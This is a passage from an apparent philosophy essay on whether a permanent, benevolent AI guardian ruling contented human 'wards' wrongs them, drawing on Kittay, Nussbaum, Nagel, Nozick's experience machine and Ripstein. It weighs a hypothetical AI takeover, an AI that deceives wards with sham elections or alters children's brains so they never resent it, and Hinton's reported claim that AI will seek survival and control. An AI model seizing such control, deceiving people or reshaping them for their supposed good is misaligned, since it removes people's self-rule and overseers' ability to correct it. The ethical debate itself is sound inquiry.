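Even above the threshold, a ward may be owed something. Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguished infringing a right, which means acting against it, from violating it, which means doing so without justification. Someone who breaks a cabin window to get in and survive a blizzard infringes the owner's right and should pay for the window. On this view, a guardian that took over to save lives should at least give power back if people could ever manage without it, which would be a serious problem for a guardian meant to be permanent.

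A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, has to put a price on self-rule:

- 25 million people a year, each gaining 20 years, gain 500 million years of life.
- Shared among 8.3 billion wards, this is about 0.06 years each, or 22 days.
- So the guardian is worth having if wardship makes a year of life worse by less than the loss of 22 days would.

Hedonists would readily accept the guardian because they would say that wardship does not make a contented ward worse off. Someone who valued self-rule at a tenth of a good life would refuse, because losing it would be equivalent to losing more than 36 days of good life each year. Consequentialists therefore need not favour guardianship, but they must change their minds if the numbers change.

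The comparison also depends on what would happen without a guardian. Suppose a superintelligence that only gave advice, and that people could switch off, would save 22 million of the 25 million. Permanent rule would then save only 3 million more, or less than three days of life per ward per year. Much of what people hope for from a guardian, such as cures for cancer, does not obviously require it to rule anyone.

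Many supporters of handover would reply that a superintelligence people can switch off may not be available for long. Teslo reports that many people in San Francisco put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 per cent or higher. A 10 per cent chance of losing 8.3 billion people means 830 million expected deaths, equivalent to about 33 years of the guardian's work. If a guardian were the only way to remove that risk, a consequentialist would have to value self-rule very highly to refuse it, and many threshold deontologists would accept it too. But people might also go extinct by handing control to an AI they had wrongly judged benevolent, so the risk of extinction favours handover only if handover would reduce it.

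### What this side has to show

The arguments against the ward's complaint rely on different premises, and few of their defenders need all of these:

1. *Nobody is wronged unless her life goes worse.* Strict welfarists need this, or something close to it. It is hardest to accept when someone would be outraged if she knew what was going on, but never finds out. A threshold deontologist can reject it, because she thinks that wards are wronged but that saving lives may justify it.
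2. *The ward's contentment is good evidence that her life is going well.* Hedonists can take this almost for granted. It is more doubtful on other theories of welfare, because her contentment might be an adaptive preference, one that she formed by adjusting to limited options.
3. *Being far better at governing gives the AI a claim to govern.* Alexander's comparison with a service provider needs this. A better doctor has a claim to be heard, but patients don't usually think that she may treat them against their will.
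4. *No arrangement that leaves people in charge would do nearly as well.* Anyone who appeals to lives saved needs this, and it depends largely on what engineers can build.
5. *People have agreed to the guardianship, or their agreement is unnecessary.* Bentham could say that it is unnecessary. Anyone who follows Macklin or Pinker has to show that people agreed, and that the agreement could bind those who were born later.

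## The case that dignity survives dependence

Some philosophers who take dignity seriously deny that being looked after threatens it. Everyone begins life in someone else's care, and many people end it that way. If needing care were an affront to dignity, babies, the dying and many disabled people would have very little of it. On this view, a contented ward could rely on her guardian for everything and still have as much dignity as anyone.

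### Kittay and her daughter

The American philosopher Eva Feder Kittay has a daughter, Sesha, with cerebral palsy and a severe intellectual disability. Sesha cannot speak, walk on her own or feed herself. She loves music and playing in water, and Kittay writes in *Equality, Dignity and Disability* that Sesha has in most ways a wonderful life.

When Sesha was 32 she moved into a small group home. One day someone wheeled her from the bathroom to her bedroom completely covered by a towel, but the corridor was close to the lounge, and young men who lived or worked there might have seen her. The agency's director said this offended Sesha's dignity, and insisted that staff convert an equipment room further back in the home into a bedroom for her. The director later told Kittay that she had been remembering a state institution where she worked around 1960. Ten or twelve naked men at a time went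 through the dormitory there to a large room, where staff hosed them down.

Kittay admired the director but wondered what the offence was, since carers handle Sesha's body all day. Perhaps Sesha was embarrassed and could not say so, or had grown used to being handled. The usual account, which bases dignity on the capacity to choose, covers those cases because the director was guessing what Sesha would have chosen. But perhaps Sesha cannot feel this kind of embarrassment at all. Then either she had no dignity to offend, or dignity rests on something other than the capacity to choose. Kittay thinks it rests on care.

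Kittay regards the care that humans routinely give the sick, the disabled and the frail as a moral capacity just as distinctive as reasoning from principles. Someone who cares for another person responds to that person's irreplaceable worth. Everyone who survives infancy has received such care, so everyone can say "I too am some mother's child". Kittay uses "mother" to mean any woman or man who takes responsibility for a dependent person and sees that person's well-being as bound up with their own.

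Kittay's account makes dignity depend on other people, because she says that dignity must be perceived to exist. She accepts that a newborn whom nobody would have taken in does not yet have equal dignity, though it may share in the dignity of the species. Many readers will find this harder to believe than Kant's account of dignity.

Kittay also ties dignity to being cared for by another "who is herself worthy of care". If nobody could owe care to an AI, its care might keep people healthy without confirming their worth as a mother's care does. Wards raised by human parents would still be some mother's children, but even that would be in doubt if the AI raised children too.

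### The challenge to Kantians

Sesha's case gives Kittay an argument against anyone who rests dignity on self-legislation:

1. If dignity rests on the capacity for self-legislation, a human being who never has that capacity lacks dignity.
2. Some human beings, probably including Sesha, never have it.
3. They have the same dignity as everyone else.
4. So dignity does not rest on the capacity for self-legislation.

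Kittay's criticism extends beyond Kantians. She quotes the political theorist Steven Lukes, who based equal respect partly on the capacity to form intentions and purposes. He wrote that everyone has this capacity "except the mentally defective or deranged", and he was not troubled by excluding them.

A Kantian can grant dignity to babies, who will acquire the capacity for reason, and perhaps to people with dementia, who once had it, but Kittay's daughter Sesha has never had it and will not acquire it. The Kantian could say that Sesha shares in the dignity of a rational species. Kittay thinks this would give her dignity only through her connection to others. Such dignity would forbid certain treatment of her, as we forbid certain treatment of corpses, without recognising any worth of her own.

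Some philosophers reject the third premise and hold that moral status depends on each individual's own mental capacities. Others think no argument should shake certain convictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* gives the example that it is terribly wrong to perform painful and dangerous experiments on a human being who cannot consent and would not benefit. It counts Kittay among those who would not give up this conviction. They seem right about the experiments, but several theories could explain why the experiments are wrong, and not all of them imply that Sesha has equal dignity.

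The Kantian would do better to concede that self-legislation is only one ground of dignity. This barely weakens her case against wardship, because she objects to the guardian ruling people who could govern themselves. Sesha shows that a person can have dignity without that ability, but this doesn't justify treating people who have the ability as if they lacked it. Insisting on spoon-feeding Kittay, who can feed herself, would fail to respect her, even though a carer respects Sesha by feeding her.

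### MacIntyre on giving and receiving

In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre complains that moral philosophers write as if everyone were a healthy adult, and mention the ill and disabled only as "them". He thinks of disability as a scale on which we all move up and down during our lives. People learn to reason about how to live only because others first looked after them, and even then they need friends to correct their mistakes. MacIntyre therefore counts acknowledging one's dependence as a virtue. He contrasts this with Aristotle's great-souled man, who likes to do favours and is ashamed to receive them.

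If MacIntyre is right, people should not feel humiliated merely because they need an AI's help. But he has in mind a network in which people both give and receive care. Adults who were looked after as babies look after babies themselves, and a nurse knows that she may one day be a patient. A superintelligence would never need such care. Its wards could still look after one another, provided it left some of that work to them.

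MacIntyre also thinks good parents and teachers help a child become an independent reasoner. Kittay agrees that reasoning depends on earlier care, but she objects to valuing care only as preparation for reasoning, since her daughter Sesha may never become an independent reasoner.

### Nussbaum on dignity and its conditions

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum wants to hold both that people can be hurt and that they can never lose their worth. *Human Dignity and Political Entitlements* (Nussbaum, 2008) begins with the Greek and Roman Stoics, who saw reason as a portion of the divine in every human being, slave or king. She admires their egalitarianism, but they thought dignity needed nothing from the world. They therefore had no objection to slavery, since they believed the soul was always free within.

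Nussbaum also rejects the Stoic view that reason is all that matters. Sentience, emotion, everyday practical thinking and the capacity for love have worth too, and other animals share in them. These capacities need help to develop and room for use, so she distinguishes three kinds of capability:

- *Basic capabilities* are untrained capacities, such as a baby's capacity to learn to speak.
- *Internal capabilities* are trained capacities, such as an educated adult's ability to argue about politics.
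- *Combined capabilities* are trained capacities together with circumstances in which the person can use them.

An educated woman under a regime that bans free speech has what Nussbaum calls the internal capability to speak freely, but not the combined capability, which also requires conditions that let her use it. Nussbaum says that unjust imprisonment does not reduce a person's worth, but it prevents her from using the capacities that give her that worth. Respecting dignity therefore means "creating conditions favorable for development and choice", and a just society gives everyone at least a threshold level of ten capabilities.

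The contented ward resembles the woman who cannot speak freely. The ward may be better educated than anyone alive today and able to think well about where civilisation should go, but she has no say in it. On Nussbaum's view, she keeps her worth but lacks part of a life worthy of it, because political participation is on Nussbaum's list of central capabilities. Her guardian could not make up for this with better health or more play, since Nussbaum allows no trade-offs below the minimum threshold for each capability.

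Kittay likes Nussbaum's list of capabilities but objects to its use as a norm. Nussbaum wrote in 2002 that a life with no possibility at all of exercising certain capabilities is not fully a human life, and she treats a life like that of Kittay's daughter, Sesha, as tragic. Kittay replies that Sesha's life is full of joy and "richly human", although she will never take part in politics. Kittay seems right that a good human life can lack politics. But Sesha can't take part because of her impairment, whereas people who are wards of an AI can't because their guardian prevents them.

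### Dignity as a gift

Christians believe that God gives every human being dignity by creating them in his image, so people don't have to earn it and can't lose it. This view avoids the question of which capacities matter. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, a papal letter setting out Catholic teaching, belongs to this tradition and concerns "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, on the condition of industrial workers.

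If dignity is a gift from God, Sesha has it whether or not she can reason, and the abandoned newborn has it even if nobody comes to care for it. People who do not believe in God will need another explanation of why Sesha and the newborn have dignity.

A Catholic who holds this view can still worry about control by machines. Leo's predecessor, Francis, told G7 leaders in June 2024 that forcing people to depend on the choices of machines would condemn humanity to a future without hope. He wanted humans to keep proper control over what AI programs choose, and said that "human dignity itself depends on it."

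Francis presumably meant a dignified way of living, rather than God-given worth, when he tied dignity to who controls a computer program. *Dignitas Infinita*, a declaration the Vatican had published two months earlier, distinguishes the two. So a Catholic can think that everyone depends on God and still object to depending on a machine in the same way.

### Supporting a person's will

Disabled people have long experience of guardianship, and many have campaigned against it. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) guarantees them equal recognition before the law. In *General comment No. 1 (2014)*, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities interprets this to mean that countries must abolish guardianship, not just offer an alternative alongside it.

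The committee distinguishes mental capacity, which is skill at making decisions, from legal capacity, which is the standing to hold rights and act on them, for example by signing a contract or refusing an operation. Courts often take away a person's legal capacity because she lacks mental capacity. The committee says that even a real lack of decision-making skill does not justify this, and that the person should get support instead.

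Suppose a man with Down's syndrome inherits money and wants to spend most of it on a canal boat. A supporter might explain the mooring fees in plain words, take him to see the boat in winter, and go with him to the bank. If he still wants the boat, he buys it. A guardian might listen just as patiently and then put the money in a savings account. Both may be kind and may have advised against the boat, but with a supporter the man makes the final decision.

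The committee lists three marks of a regime that substitutes someone else's decisions for the person's own:

- It removes the person's legal capacity, even for a single decision.
- Someone else can appoint the decision-maker, even against the person's will.
- The decision-maker goes by the person's supposed best interests instead of her will and preferences.

The original text joined these with "and", but in 2018 the committee issued a correction that replaced it with "or". The change would matter a great deal for an AI guardian that let people marry and sign contracts as they pleased. It could have argued under the old wording that it was not a substitute decision-maker because it removed nobody's legal capacity, but under the new wording it is one if it bases its decisions on what it believes is best for people.

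When nobody can find out what a person wants, perhaps because she is unconscious, the committee asks for the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences. A determined guardian could pass off almost any decision as an interpretation. The committee's safeguards include protection against manipulation and a way for third parties to challenge a supporter. The person must also be free to refuse, change or end support at any time, a freedom that a ward by definition lacks.

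Governments have been slow to comply. In 2025 the committee was still worried about how many disabled people in Finland were under guardianship (International Disability Alliance, 2025). But the committee wrote its comment after consulting disabled people's organisations, whose members know more than most about depending on others. They wanted help that was accountable to them, rather than independence from help.

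A superintelligence could give people this kind of help with nearly everything. It could explain their options, predict the results, and carry out what they decided. This would be harder for humanity as a whole, because people disagree. They would need elections or something like them to settle what the AI should do, and the AI would have to accept the result even if it had advised against it.

### The dignity of risk

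Robert Perske, who directed an association for children with intellectual disabilities in Omaha, won an award that paid for a study trip to Sweden and Denmark. *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (Perske, 1972), whose title uses the term of its time, describes people with intellectual disabilities operating heavy punch presses and living in buildings with dangerous spiral staircases. A youth club in Stockholm gave them full membership only once they could find their own way to its clubroom in the city centre. One Swedish foreman supervised fifteen deaf teenagers and young men who worked on lathes. They could not hear when a machine was about to break, so he taught them to watch for it.

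Perske also tells of a ten-year-old boy who wandered away from an institution and got lost in the woods in freezing weather. Two teenage residents offered to help search, but had to wait while a staff member got permission. The teenagers found him. Perske argues that removing all risk damages people's development and sense of dignity, and lowers them in the eyes of others. He concludes that there can be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety".

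Perske gives no accident figures, so his stories cannot show how much harm the risks caused. But the idea has lasted. Meadours and Gaventa, in *Dignity of Risk*, also warn that families and policymakers who want to protect disabled people can take away important choices. James Meadours is a self-advocate, a disabled person who campaigns on his own behalf.

An AI guardian could follow Perske's advice and still be a guardian. He wanted people to have a "fair and prudent share" of risk, but in practice staff often decided how much that was. The leaders of the Stockholm clubs would sometimes take members on an outing and then arrange to be "called away", so that the members had to manage alone. A superintelligence could do the same for everyone by leaving enough real dangers, such as avalanches and bankruptcies, to keep people brave. The UN committee speaks of a *right* to take risks and make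 mistakes, and someone with that right does not have to wait for a guardian to decide how much danger would do her good.

### Hinton's mothers and Li's objection

At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton proposed that companies give AI "maternal instincts". Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying, "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies." *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports his argument that people should not count on dominating a smart enough AI, because it will try to stay alive and get more control. Hinton knows of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, "which is a mother being controlled by her baby".

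Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision researcher who runs the company World Labs, disagreed at another session of the conference. According to zhangxinyue (2025), she called this "the wrong way to frame it" and asked for "human-centered AI that preserves human dignity and agency."

Hinton admitted that he did not know how to build such an AI. TechCentral.ie cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who points out that maternal care in humans depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. This casts doubt on whether the plan would work, but Li's objection would apply even if it did.

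Li did not spell out what she meant by dignity. If she meant worth, Kittay could reply that babies have as much of it as anyone. Her mention of agency suggests that she was thinking of what adults can do and babies cannot, and on this point Hinton's comparison is weak. A baby's cry brings its mother but makes no claim on her. Like the whimper in Darwall's example of the stepped-on foot, it lets her know that something is wrong. She then decides what the trouble is and what to do about it, and may put the baby to bed when it wants to stay up. The baby strongly influences whether she attends to it but has very little influence over how. That might be enough to keep humanity alive, which is what Hinton wants. But an AI that treated people as babies could dismiss their objections as signs of tiredness.

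Ordinary mothers also try to make themselves less necessary. They answer a baby's babbling as if it were talk, and within a few years the child can argue with them. Gheaus justifies parents' power by what children need, and most children come to need less of that power as they grow. Hinton expects the AI mothers to keep their maternal instinct, but in the reports of his talk he does not mention the babies growing up.

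A defender of Hinton could point out that Kittay's daughter, Sesha, will never leave her care. Kittay compares parents like herself to St Kevin in Seamus Heaney's poem, who holds out his hand for weeks so that a blackbird can nest in it, but in her version one chick never flies away. Permanent care can clearly be good care. But Sesha needs it because no amount of help would enable her to live on her own. If she began to speak, a good carer would ask her what she wanted and take the answer seriously, and the people in the care of Hinton's AI mothers could speak from the start.

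## Whether someone can be wronged without noticing

A ward who believes that her country's elections still settle something does not notice that an AI makes her decisions, just as a baby does not notice that its mother makes his. Strict welfarists say that nobody has wronged this ward unless her life goes worse as a result. Someone who thinks she has been wronged could argue that her life does go worse, although she never finds out. Or he could argue that her guardian wrongs her even if her life goes as well as it could, much as a surgeon wrongs a patient by removing a mole without consent.

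### Nagel's two men

In *Death*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel (1970) asks how dying can be bad for someone who will not be there to mind it. He points out that if things are bad for people only when they suffer from them, we would have to stop counting other things besides death as misfortunes. A man's friends could betray him, ridicule him behind his back and despise him while being polite to his face, and on this view nothing bad would have happened to him as long as he never suffered as a result.

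Someone who denies that people can be wronged without noticing can say that betrayal is bad only because people suffer when they learn of it. Nagel thinks we should ask why they suffer. If betrayal is bad for a person even before they find out, it is easy to see why finding out hurts.

Nagel's other example is an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies his few remaining desires, and he does not mind his condition. He was in the same condition at three months old, and nobody pitied him then. Yet most people would say that something terrible has happened to him. Nagel explains this by comparing the man's present state with the person he was and the person he could be now. A misfortune can be the gap between how someone's life is going and how it could have gone.

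The injured man seems much like a contented ward. He is comfortable, and someone else runs his life well and always will. If Nagel is right about him, something bad may have happened to the ward even though she is content.

Unlike the injured man, the ward keeps an adult mind. She can read, argue, fall in love and understand what her guardian is. His injury took nearly everything that makes an adult's life worth having, whereas her guardian has taken control of certain decisions, and people disagree about how much a good life depends on making those oneself. His misfortune was also caused by the injury, and his custodian is doing what can be done for him. The ward has no injury, so if she has suffered a misfortune, it must be the guardianship itself. Her condition would be more like his if Krook is right that people who stop making decisions lose the skill.

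Nagel also has to explain which unrealised possibilities count as losses. He says that blindness is not a misfortune for a mole, and would not be one for a man if human beings were naturally blind. After two centuries of guardianship, being a ward might seem as natural to people as blindness is to moles. But unlike a mole's blindness, wardship could be ended by choice, since the guardian could step down and give people back their self-rule. Nagel also doubts that what is normal settles the matter. He observes that the fact that everyone dies within a few score years does not show that living longer would not be good.

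### The experience requirement

According to the experience requirement, which many hedonists accept, nothing is good or bad for a person unless it affects her experience. Of Nagel's men, only the betrayed man is a counterexample. His experience is just what it would have been if his friends had been loyal, so anyone who thinks the betrayal is bad for him has to reject the requirement. The brain injury changes everything the injured man experiences, so someone who accepts the requirement can agree that he has lost a great deal, including all the adult pleasures he would have had. His case is a counterexample only to the stronger claim that nothing is bad for people unless they mind it.

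The unaware ward resembles the betrayed man, at least if her days feel exactly as they would have under a real democracy that made the same decisions. The ward who knows about her guardian and doesn't mind is more like the injured man. Her guardian does affect her experience, and the dispute in her case is over whether something she doesn't mind can be bad for her.

Jennifer Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, warns that philosophers also use "experience requirement" for a weaker idea, that nobody has a good life without good experiences. Sumner, the welfarist, accepts this idea. He thinks well-being requires happiness, but that happiness counts for less if it depends on false information. On his theory, as Hawkins explains it, a person can be worse off than she thinks but never better off. Even a welfarist can therefore hold that the unaware ward's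 life is going worse than it seems to her.

Willem van der Deijl offers one of the few direct arguments for the strong version in *The Sentience Argument for Experientialism about Welfare* (2021). He says a theory of well-being should tell us which things can be well or badly off, as well as what makes them so. A plausible answer is that all and only sentient beings can, which includes dogs and excludes clouds. But if loyal friends are good for a man whether or not he ever feels the difference, it is puzzling that a being must be able to feel to have any welfare, and that health is not good for an oak. The experience requirement avoids the puzzle because it implies that nothing can be good or bad for a thing without experiences.

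Van der Deijl grants that his opponents can usually solve this problem, though he finds the steps they have to take unattractive. But one of those steps seems fairly natural. Suppose that a person's good consists in getting what she wants, and that only beings with feelings can want anything. Then the oak has no welfare, and the betrayed man, who wants his friends to be loyal, has a misfortune he will never notice. The sentience argument shows that the requirement has the advantage of simplicity, but the betrayed man's case remains about as strong as it was.

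### The experience machine

The best-known argument against the requirement is in Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). He imagines a machine that can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would not know you were in the tank. Nozick expects readers to refuse to plug in, and he infers that something matters to us besides how our lives feel. He suggests that we want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with a reality that nobody made for us.

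The contented ward's friends, job and weather are real, unlike those of someone floating in the tank of Nozick's experience machine. She is closer to a user of his "result machine", which he mentions only briefly and which brings about in the world whatever results you would have brought about yourself. What disturbs him most about all these machines is "their living of our lives for us", which is also a fair description of what people dislike about guardianship. But nearly all the experiments are about the experience machine, so they are relevant to the ward only through the experience requirement.

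Philosophers long took it for granted that most people would refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine. Dan Weijers tested this by surveying first-year philosophy and marketing students for *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). Of the 79 who read Nozick's scenario, 66 (about 84 per cent) preferred reality. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused showed signs of rejecting the terms of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others said they had responsibilities to other people, which is a good reason to stay out of the machine but doesn't show whether life in it would be good for the person inside.

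The philosopher Felipe De Brigard had already reversed the question in a 2010 study. In the scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man in a black jacket and sunglasses comes to your door one Saturday morning and tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program. He apologizes and asks whether you want to be unplugged.

De Brigard asked students whether they would stay in an experience machine, giving different students different information about their life outside it. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reports that 87 per cent chose to stay when told they were really inmates of a maximum security prison, as did 50 per cent when told they were really millionaires in Monaco. In another version, which stressed that life outside would be nothing like the life they knew, the figure was 59 per cent.

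If people cared a great deal about reality for its own sake, they should be about as keen to leave the machine as they are to stay out of it. De Brigard attributes the difference to status quo bias, a tendency to prefer the way things are simply because they are that way. Students want to stay in the life they already have, or imagine they have always had, whether it is in the real world or in a machine.

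De Brigard's often repeated finding that only 13 per cent chose reality needs some care, because it comes from the prison version, which had just 24 student participants, and someone can value reality very highly and still not want to live in prison. The Monaco result is more informative, but leaving the machine would also mean losing everyone you have ever known, as Basil Smith objected in 2011. Weijers agrees that this may exaggerate the bias, though he thinks much of it would remain. Hawkins has a more basic doubt, which is that a hedonist has to say life in a perfect machine is the *best* life, whereas De Brigard's question tests whether people think life in an ordinary one is bad enough to leave.

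Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking students about a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and he will not remember choosing. Weijers told the students to ignore the effects on anyone else and say what would be best for Boris. About 55 per cent chose the machine.

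The wording matters for wardship because people in this version of the machine only *felt* as if they were making autonomous decisions. In a version Weijers had used a year earlier, they really did make them, and 75 of 124 students, or about 60 per cent, chose the machine. The share was five or six percentage points lower when the decisions weren't real, a gap that could easily be chance in samples of this size. The comparison is too rough to prove much, but it gives no sign that these students thought it was very important to Boris's well-being that he make his own decisions.

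Rowland objects that Boris's life in the machine is also far more enjoyable, so students may have valued reality but valued pleasure more. Rowland therefore rewrote the story to make the two lives equally happy and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Of these, 73 (90 per cent) chose reality for Boris. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises the survey for not letting people answer that the lives were equally good. It adds that anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose reality when both lives are equally happy. Rowland asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference, so the missing option probably did not create the result. The second criticism is harder to answer, because the survey shows that people prefer reality when they lose no happiness by choosing it, but not how much happiness they would give up for it.

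In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 29 per cent of people accepted an experience machine when offered one, and 53 per cent accepted when offered a pill instead. According to the encyclopedia, these are different choices because the pill changes how people feel about the world without changing what they perceive. The pill is therefore a closer match for a ward whose guardian alters her brain so that she won't mind being a ward, since she still sees her situation accurately.

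In 2021 Inglis asked people at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is plugged into a machine that produces a constant heroin-like high. Only 5.3 per cent thought it a good future that we should try to achieve. Unlike most of these studies, this one asked about a fate shared by everyone, as a handover to AI would be. The comparison is limited, though, because nobody in that future does anything, while wards could still write novels and bring up children.

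In earlier experiments, some people who rejected the experience machine for themselves said they would still advise a stranger to enter it permanently. This looked like a sign of bias, and some philosophers replied that experts are immune to it. Guido Löhr reports evidence against that reply in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers he tested were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the scenario. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) now mentions risk aversion as well as status quo bias, and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

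These experiments weaken Nozick's argument but give little support to the experience requirement. The refusal of 84 per cent of students to enter the tank is no longer strong evidence that reality is good for people. If only experience mattered, though, nobody choosing purely for Boris's sake should have picked the less enjoyable life, yet nearly half of Weijers's students did. Status quo bias would also distort any survey about guardianship. People who run their own affairs would tend to reject guardianship partly because it would be a change, and people who had grown up under it might reject self-rule for the same reason.

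### What the unaware ward has lost

Hawkins prefers a version of the thought experiment, adapted from Roger Crisp, in which nobody chooses anything. Molly lives happily to the age of 100. Scientists put her twin, Polly, into a machine just after birth, and it gives her exactly the same experiences as Molly for life. If Molly had the better life, the experience requirement is false. Many people will think she did, but this is again an intuition, and a hedonist may not share it.

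Hawkins then asks why Molly's life would be better. Perhaps it is because the things Polly wanted, such as visiting Japan, never happened. Or perhaps it is because Polly was wrong about nearly everything in her life. Either problem can occur without the other, since someone can get what she wants without ever learning of it, or learn that she did not get it.

They also have different implications for guardianship. Suppose the unaware ward wants her vote to count, and it doesn't. If her misfortune is ignorance, the guardian could end it by telling her the truth, without changing anything else. If her misfortune is that she isn't getting what she wants, telling her wouldn't help, and the guardian would have to make her vote count.

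The ward who knows about her guardian and does not want a vote has lost nothing on either explanation, because she is not mistaken about her situation and has no unfulfilled wishes. To show that guardianship harms her, someone would have to argue that self-rule is good for people whether or not they want it. Nozick similarly thinks contact with reality is important whether or not we desire it. But the cases of the betrayed man and the twins don't support the claim about self-rule, because the man wanted loyal friends and Polly wanted to go to Japan.

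### A nap in someone else's bed

In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the Kant scholar Arthur Ripstein gives an example of a wrong that does no harm. While you are out, he lets himself into your house without damaging the lock and takes a nap in your bed. He has brought his own sheets, clean pyjamas and a hairnet. He leaves everything as he found it, and you never know he was there. Your life has gone no worse, but he has still wronged you. Ripstein's explanation is that you are entitled to decide who uses your home and for what, and he has used it without your permission.

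Welfarists could say, as they do about the surgeon, that Ripstein has broken a useful rule. He has, but this does not explain why you have a complaint and your neighbour does not. If the wrong were weakening a useful rule, he would have wronged everyone on your street.

The legal philosophers John Gardner and Stephen Shute make a similar argument about a much graver wrong in *The Wrongness of Rape* (2000). They consider a man who rapes an unconscious woman who suffers no injury and never learns what he did. He has plainly wronged her, so the wrong cannot consist in the trauma that usually follows. They add that victims who do find out are horrified because they were wronged, so their horror cannot be what made the act wrong. Gardner and Shute think the wrong is that the rapist used a person as if she were a thing.

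This explanation does not fit a benevolent guardian, which wants nothing from its ward and so does not use her. But their point about horror still applies. If the unaware ward discovered that her country's elections were only for show, she would probably be angry about something that had been true all along.

Thomas Hill, an American Kantian, discusses a wrong much closer to guardianship in *Autonomy and Benevolent Lies* (1984). He asks why we should object to a lie told for a person's good if it works and the person never detects it. Suppose a woman's brother writes to ask her to invest her savings in his farm. Her husband knows that the farm will fail, so he hides the letter and tells her that her brother has sold the farm. She keeps her money and lives happily. The husband has not used her, and as far as she or anyone else can tell, he has not made her life worse.

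In Hill's view, someone who wants to run her own life wants to make real choices in the world as it is. The husband left his wife with the feeling of choosing but took away a choice she had. He also made sure she would never complain. If dignity means the standing to make claims, she still has that standing but no opportunity to use it against him.

### From the nap to the guardian

The argument from these cases to wardship goes roughly like this:

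1. The man who naps in your bed, the rapist whose victim never finds out, and the husband who lies all wrong someone, even if her life goes no worse and she never notices.
2. The best explanation is that a person has authority over certain matters, such as her home, her body and her own decisions, and anyone who settles them without her permission wrongs her.
3. How her life goes and, together with other people, how her society is run are among these matters.
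4. A permanent AI guardian settles them without her permission.
5. So it wrongs her, even if her life goes no worse and she never notices.

Step 3 is easier to accept when the AI chooses whom a ward dates and what she eats than when it chooses the direction of civilisation. Those personal choices are hers to make if any are. She never had that authority over civilisation by herself, but people can hold authority jointly. If six cousins own a field and a stranger ploughs it without asking any of them, he wrongs all six, although none of them could have given him permission alone.

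Step 4 causes more trouble, because the people in the examples would all object if they knew. You would tell the man to get out of your bed, and the wife would tell her husband that he should have shown her the letter. We take this for granted when we say that the man and the husband lack permission. But the ward who shrugs already knows her situation and does not object to it.

If you come home early, find the man asleep and decide you don't mind, you might be forgiving him, in which case he did wrong you. But suppose he comes every afternoon for a year, and you know about it and have started leaving the heating on for him. It would be odd to call him a trespasser on the three-hundredth afternoon, because by then your behaviour amounts to permission, even though you never said yes.

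If you don't mind a man staying in your house, that amounts to permission only because you can withdraw it. If your sister comes to stay and needs the bed, he has to go. Suppose instead that he has changed the locks and would stay whatever you said. You still don't mind him, and you still leave the heating on, but your goodwill is no longer the reason he is there. A ward who knows she is one and doesn't mind is in the same position, because her guardian would carry on in the same way if she began to mind.

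Ripstein's argument can cover the ward who knows her position and doesn't mind it, but only if we add that not minding doesn't count as permission from someone who can't refuse. That premise comes from the objection that republicans such as Pettit make to power nobody can check. The nap example doesn't support it, so readers whom Pettit hasn't convinced will find little reason there to change their minds about this ward.

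The unaware ward's guardian, by contrast, settles things without asking her and also deceives her, so its conduct resembles both the nap and the benevolent lie. The guardian might reply that she wouldn't much mind if she found out. If that is true, her complaint may be smaller. But a man who guesses correctly that you won't mind lending him your bed should still ask, and a superintelligence could ask with almost no effort.

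A ward whose guardian altered her so that she would not mind also has a complaint, if she would have refused the alteration beforehand. Suppose the man slips something into your coffee that makes you fond of strangers, and you then offer him the bed. Your offer does not excuse his drugging you. For the same reason, it matters little here that half the people in Hindriks and Douven's study would take a pill to feel better. They were choosing for themselves, and their answers do not show that anyone may give them the pill in secret.

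It is harder to say whether people born under a guardian are wronged. If people have joint authority over how their society is run, those born later have it too, just as a girl who inherits a house with a stranger living in it still owns the house and can object to him. But a guardian that has raised a child from birth to be content has not overridden any earlier refusal, because she was never in a position to refuse. Nor can she complain merely that someone shaped what she minds, since all parents do that.

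## Whether the contentment of wards counts in favour of their condition

When a grown woman says she is content, people usually believe her, although her parents had a large part in shaping what she minds. A ward's contentment is harder to weigh, because the guardian she is content with also decided what else she could have. Consider four wards, all comfortable and none of them minding, who came to be that way differently:

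- Ruth sat on a town council before the AI took charge, and she campaigned against the handover. She was furious for two years. Ten years on she grows dahlias and can't think why she cared so much about car parks.
- Tomas was born forty years after the handover. Choosing a government by counting votes seems to him about as sensible as choosing a surgeon that way.
- Iris would have grown up resentful. The guardian foresaw this when she was small, and altered her schooling and a little of her brain chemistry so that she never did.
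- Edwin also grew up under the guardian. He read the case against it, argued that side for a year, and concluded that the arrangement is right.

A hedonist need not ask how the wards became content, but most other people who cite that contentment treat it as evidence of something else, and such evidence can be misleading.

### The fox and the grapes

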